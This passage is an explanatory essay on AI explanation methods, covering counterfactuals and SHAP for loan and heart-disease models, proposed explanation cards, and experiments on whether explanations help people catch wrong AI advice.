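This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a case close to the real one that would have led to a different decision. If the model gives each applicant *x* a score *f*(*x*) and approves those who score at least *t*, a counterfactual for a refused applicant is a nearby point *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*. Software finds one by altering the application until the decision changes.

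### What the applicant assumes

The applicant might plan to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that she is assuming more than the bank told her. She assumes that extra savings never hurt, so $16,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more. She may also assume that the bank treats similar people alike, so a colleague with $4,800 would get a loan after saving another $10,000.

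All three assumptions can be wrong. As an extreme example, suppose the model approves people with her income only if they are exactly 32 and have between $13,500 and $14,500.

| Case | Age | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant today | 32 | $4,000 | Refused |
| The bank's suggestion | 32 | $14,000 | Approved |
| She saves more than the bank suggested | 32 | $16,000 | Refused |
| She takes two years to save the money | 34 | $14,000 | Refused |
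| Her colleague also adds $10,000 | 32 | $14,800 | Refused |

The bank's explanation is still correct, because it only describes the second row.

Models trained on data can have similar gaps, even though no bank would choose this rule. Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree on Californian survey data to predict whether people have a high income. For someone with a bachelor's degree who worked 25 hours a week, the counterfactual was a master's degree and 32 hours. The researchers could guarantee the high-income prediction only if the person's education stopped at a master's, so a doctorate might have undone it. A random forest, which combines many such trees, can have a much more jagged boundary between approval and refusal.

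Günther and colleagues also prove that an applicant can learn nothing from a counterfactual about how the model treats other people unless the counterfactual holds over some range of cases. The proof allows the model to be any continuous scoring function. Whatever scores 100 other applicants received, some such function gives them exactly those scores and also approves this applicant at $14,000. A promise that more savings never hurt is not enough either, because it covers only people with exactly her age and income. A guarantee of approval for everyone aged 30 to 35 with at least $14,000 in savings would be informative, because it rules out any model that refuses one of them. An applicant who knew that the bank used a simple weighted sum could conclude much more from the original explanation, but applicants rarely know this.

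### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, another widely used method, divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs:

score = average score + contribution of age + contribution of income + contribution of balance.

To calculate how much the applicant's balance contributed, SHAP replaces the balance and some of the applicant's other details with other people's, and averages the resulting scores. It then puts the real balance back and measures how much the average changes. That change depends on which other details are already in place, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the details could be put back. An invented example with two inputs shows the arithmetic.

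| Details taken from the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.45 |
| Balance only | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The contribution of the balance is

½ × [(0.35 − 0.50) + (0.20 − 0.45)] = −0.20,

and the same calculation gives −0.10 for income. Together they account for the fall from 0.50 to 0.20. A loan officer could fairly say that the balance lowered the score twice as much as the income did. But the officer could not say what would happen if the applicant saved more, because SHAP compares her with other applicants and not with a richer version of herself.

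Günther and colleagues show how this can mislead a doctor using a model for heart disease. The model gives a 43-year-old patient's age a contribution of −0.22, while the contribution for patients of 53 is about zero. The doctor might conclude that the patient's predicted risk would rise with age. But when the researchers varied one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased, even though a plot of similar patients' age contributions sloped upwards. Changing the age can also change the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which the age plot doesn't show.

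The problem disappears if the model adds up a separate curve for each input. SHAP then reproduces those curves exactly, apart from a constant. The readable pneumonia model nearly had this form, but it also included pairs of inputs, such as age and asthma.

Neither counterfactuals nor SHAP values give a mechanistic account of the model. As Bordt and colleagues note, both methods can in principle explain any decision function, and the bank does not have to disclose its model. If two models gave every applicant the same score by different computations, they would have the same counterfactuals and SHAP values, but a mechanistic account would have to distinguish them. The applicant may have little use for such an account, because she wants to know what to change, and she could learn that from a counterfactual that held over a reasonable range.

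Bordt and colleagues worry instead that the bank chooses the explanation. A firm that develops a skin-cancer tool with doctors has every reason to give them the most helpful explanation, but a bank that expects a discrimination complaint does not. Several counterfactuals may be true of the same refusal, so the bank can mention the savings account and leave out the applicant's age. They therefore think an outside examiner would usually do better to test the decisions directly, for example by submitting the same application with different ages.

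### A card for each explanation

Günther and colleagues propose that providers work out how far an explanation holds and print the result with the explanation on an explanation card. Their loan example uses a decision tree they trained on the South German Credit data, a public set of loan records with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM).

| Part of the card | What it tells the applicant |
|---|---|
| Decision and advice | The system refused the loan because you have no savings. Open a savings account and save 100 DM. |
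| How far the advice holds | It holds while you have more than 100 DM in savings and do not open a checking account. Your housing and other loans make no difference. |
| What could undo it | A new job, more dependants or other changes |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice. |

These guarantees were easy to obtain because the model is a single tree. Each application passes through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, and all applications that reach the same end point get the same decision. The researchers could read the conditions off the path. With a large random forest, the provider would have to search for a range in which the advice always works, and that range might be tiny. The applicant would then at least know from the card not to rely on the advice.

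The example card mentions age only in the part about similar applicants, so a 25-year-old who needs two years to save the money cannot tell whether turning 27 would matter. The condition about the checking account is as strange as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, and someone who knows lending would have to explain it.

The SHAP card is for doctors and more technical. It plots the contributions for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in prediction the researchers found when they varied one input, such as age, for each of these patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age.

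Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on applicants or doctors and leave such studies to future work. Their examples use only tables whose columns have clear meanings. A language model that reads a loan applicant's letter has no column for savings, and it is hard to say which letters count as similar. An ablation test, such as deleting a sentence, shows only the model's decision on one more version of the letter, with no guarantee for similar letters. Even a perfect card describes only the current model. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant has saved $10,000, the guarantee no longer applies, so she would also need to know how long the bank will honour its advice.

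### Right and wrong advice

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the loan officer who reads it. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give people advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong and show only some of them an explanation. Ideally, the explanation helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but an overall score can hide a failure to reject wrong advice.

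Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and people accept 70% of its advice, whether right or wrong. They accept 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, so they respond correctly 62 times. If an explanation simply makes them more trusting, so that they accept 80% of all advice, they accept 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones. They then respond correctly 68 times, although they catch fewer errors.

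*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found signs of this. Online workers, about 100 in each group, judged whether beer reviews were positive. Those working alone got 82% right, and the AI alone got 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI got 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on book reviews or law school admission questions either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the benefit came from the confidence figures, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand.

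In a trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice a biased model. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to identify the cause. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model, and some with a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

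| Clinicians' accuracy | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, which could easily be chance. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is estimating age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. The doctors who read the asthma curve had an easier task, because the curve was labelled.

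### Trials and reviews since 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) uses AI agents to collect and analyse studies of generative AI. In the 420 papers it covers, however, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

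The change may be real, since language models can give explanations in sentences, while older systems highlighted words. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Experiments that include explanations may differ from those without them in other ways, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The result also concerns overall performance, which can improve even if people catch fewer errors, as in the example above.

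Medical studies are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%.

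*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the better results. With explanations, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally. But accuracy improved for only 34 of them, and it fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

In the most encouraging trial of a language model, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, some with advice from GPT-4 (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

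Their figures only partly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not, so a radiologist who always followed it would have gained 5 percentage points without reading the reasoning. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it was not statistically significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without it (25% to 31%). A third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, did worse. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time.

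Three other experiments from 2026 also found that explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations improved people's overall response to advice by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and left their accuracy about the same.

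In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time when working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose at the last stage, although their accuracy did not. A bank that asked its loan officers whether explanations helped them might therefore get a misleading answer.

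### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest a reason for many of the disappointing results. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often accept the answer without checking. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants. An AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

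The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That group is very small, but the larger studies are consistent with this result. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

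This fits the checking rule from the first section. If an explanation cut the cost of the accountancy firm's check from $2 to 50 cents, the firm's threshold would rise from 98% to 99.5%, and a firm whose model was right 99% of the time would have good reason to start checking.

With the maze explanations, a wrong answer always came with a visible mistake, which is not true of the loan explanations. SHAP contributions add up to the score whether or not the refusal was justified, and a counterfactual can be true of a bad decision. The bank could make an error visible by showing the officer the facts that the model used. An officer who saw "yearly income: $5,000" next to a payslip for $50,000 could stop the refusal without understanding the model. A tool that extracts figures from company filings could also show the line it copied each figure from. This would help with misread figures, but it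 would not reveal that a model had given too much weight to a correct one.
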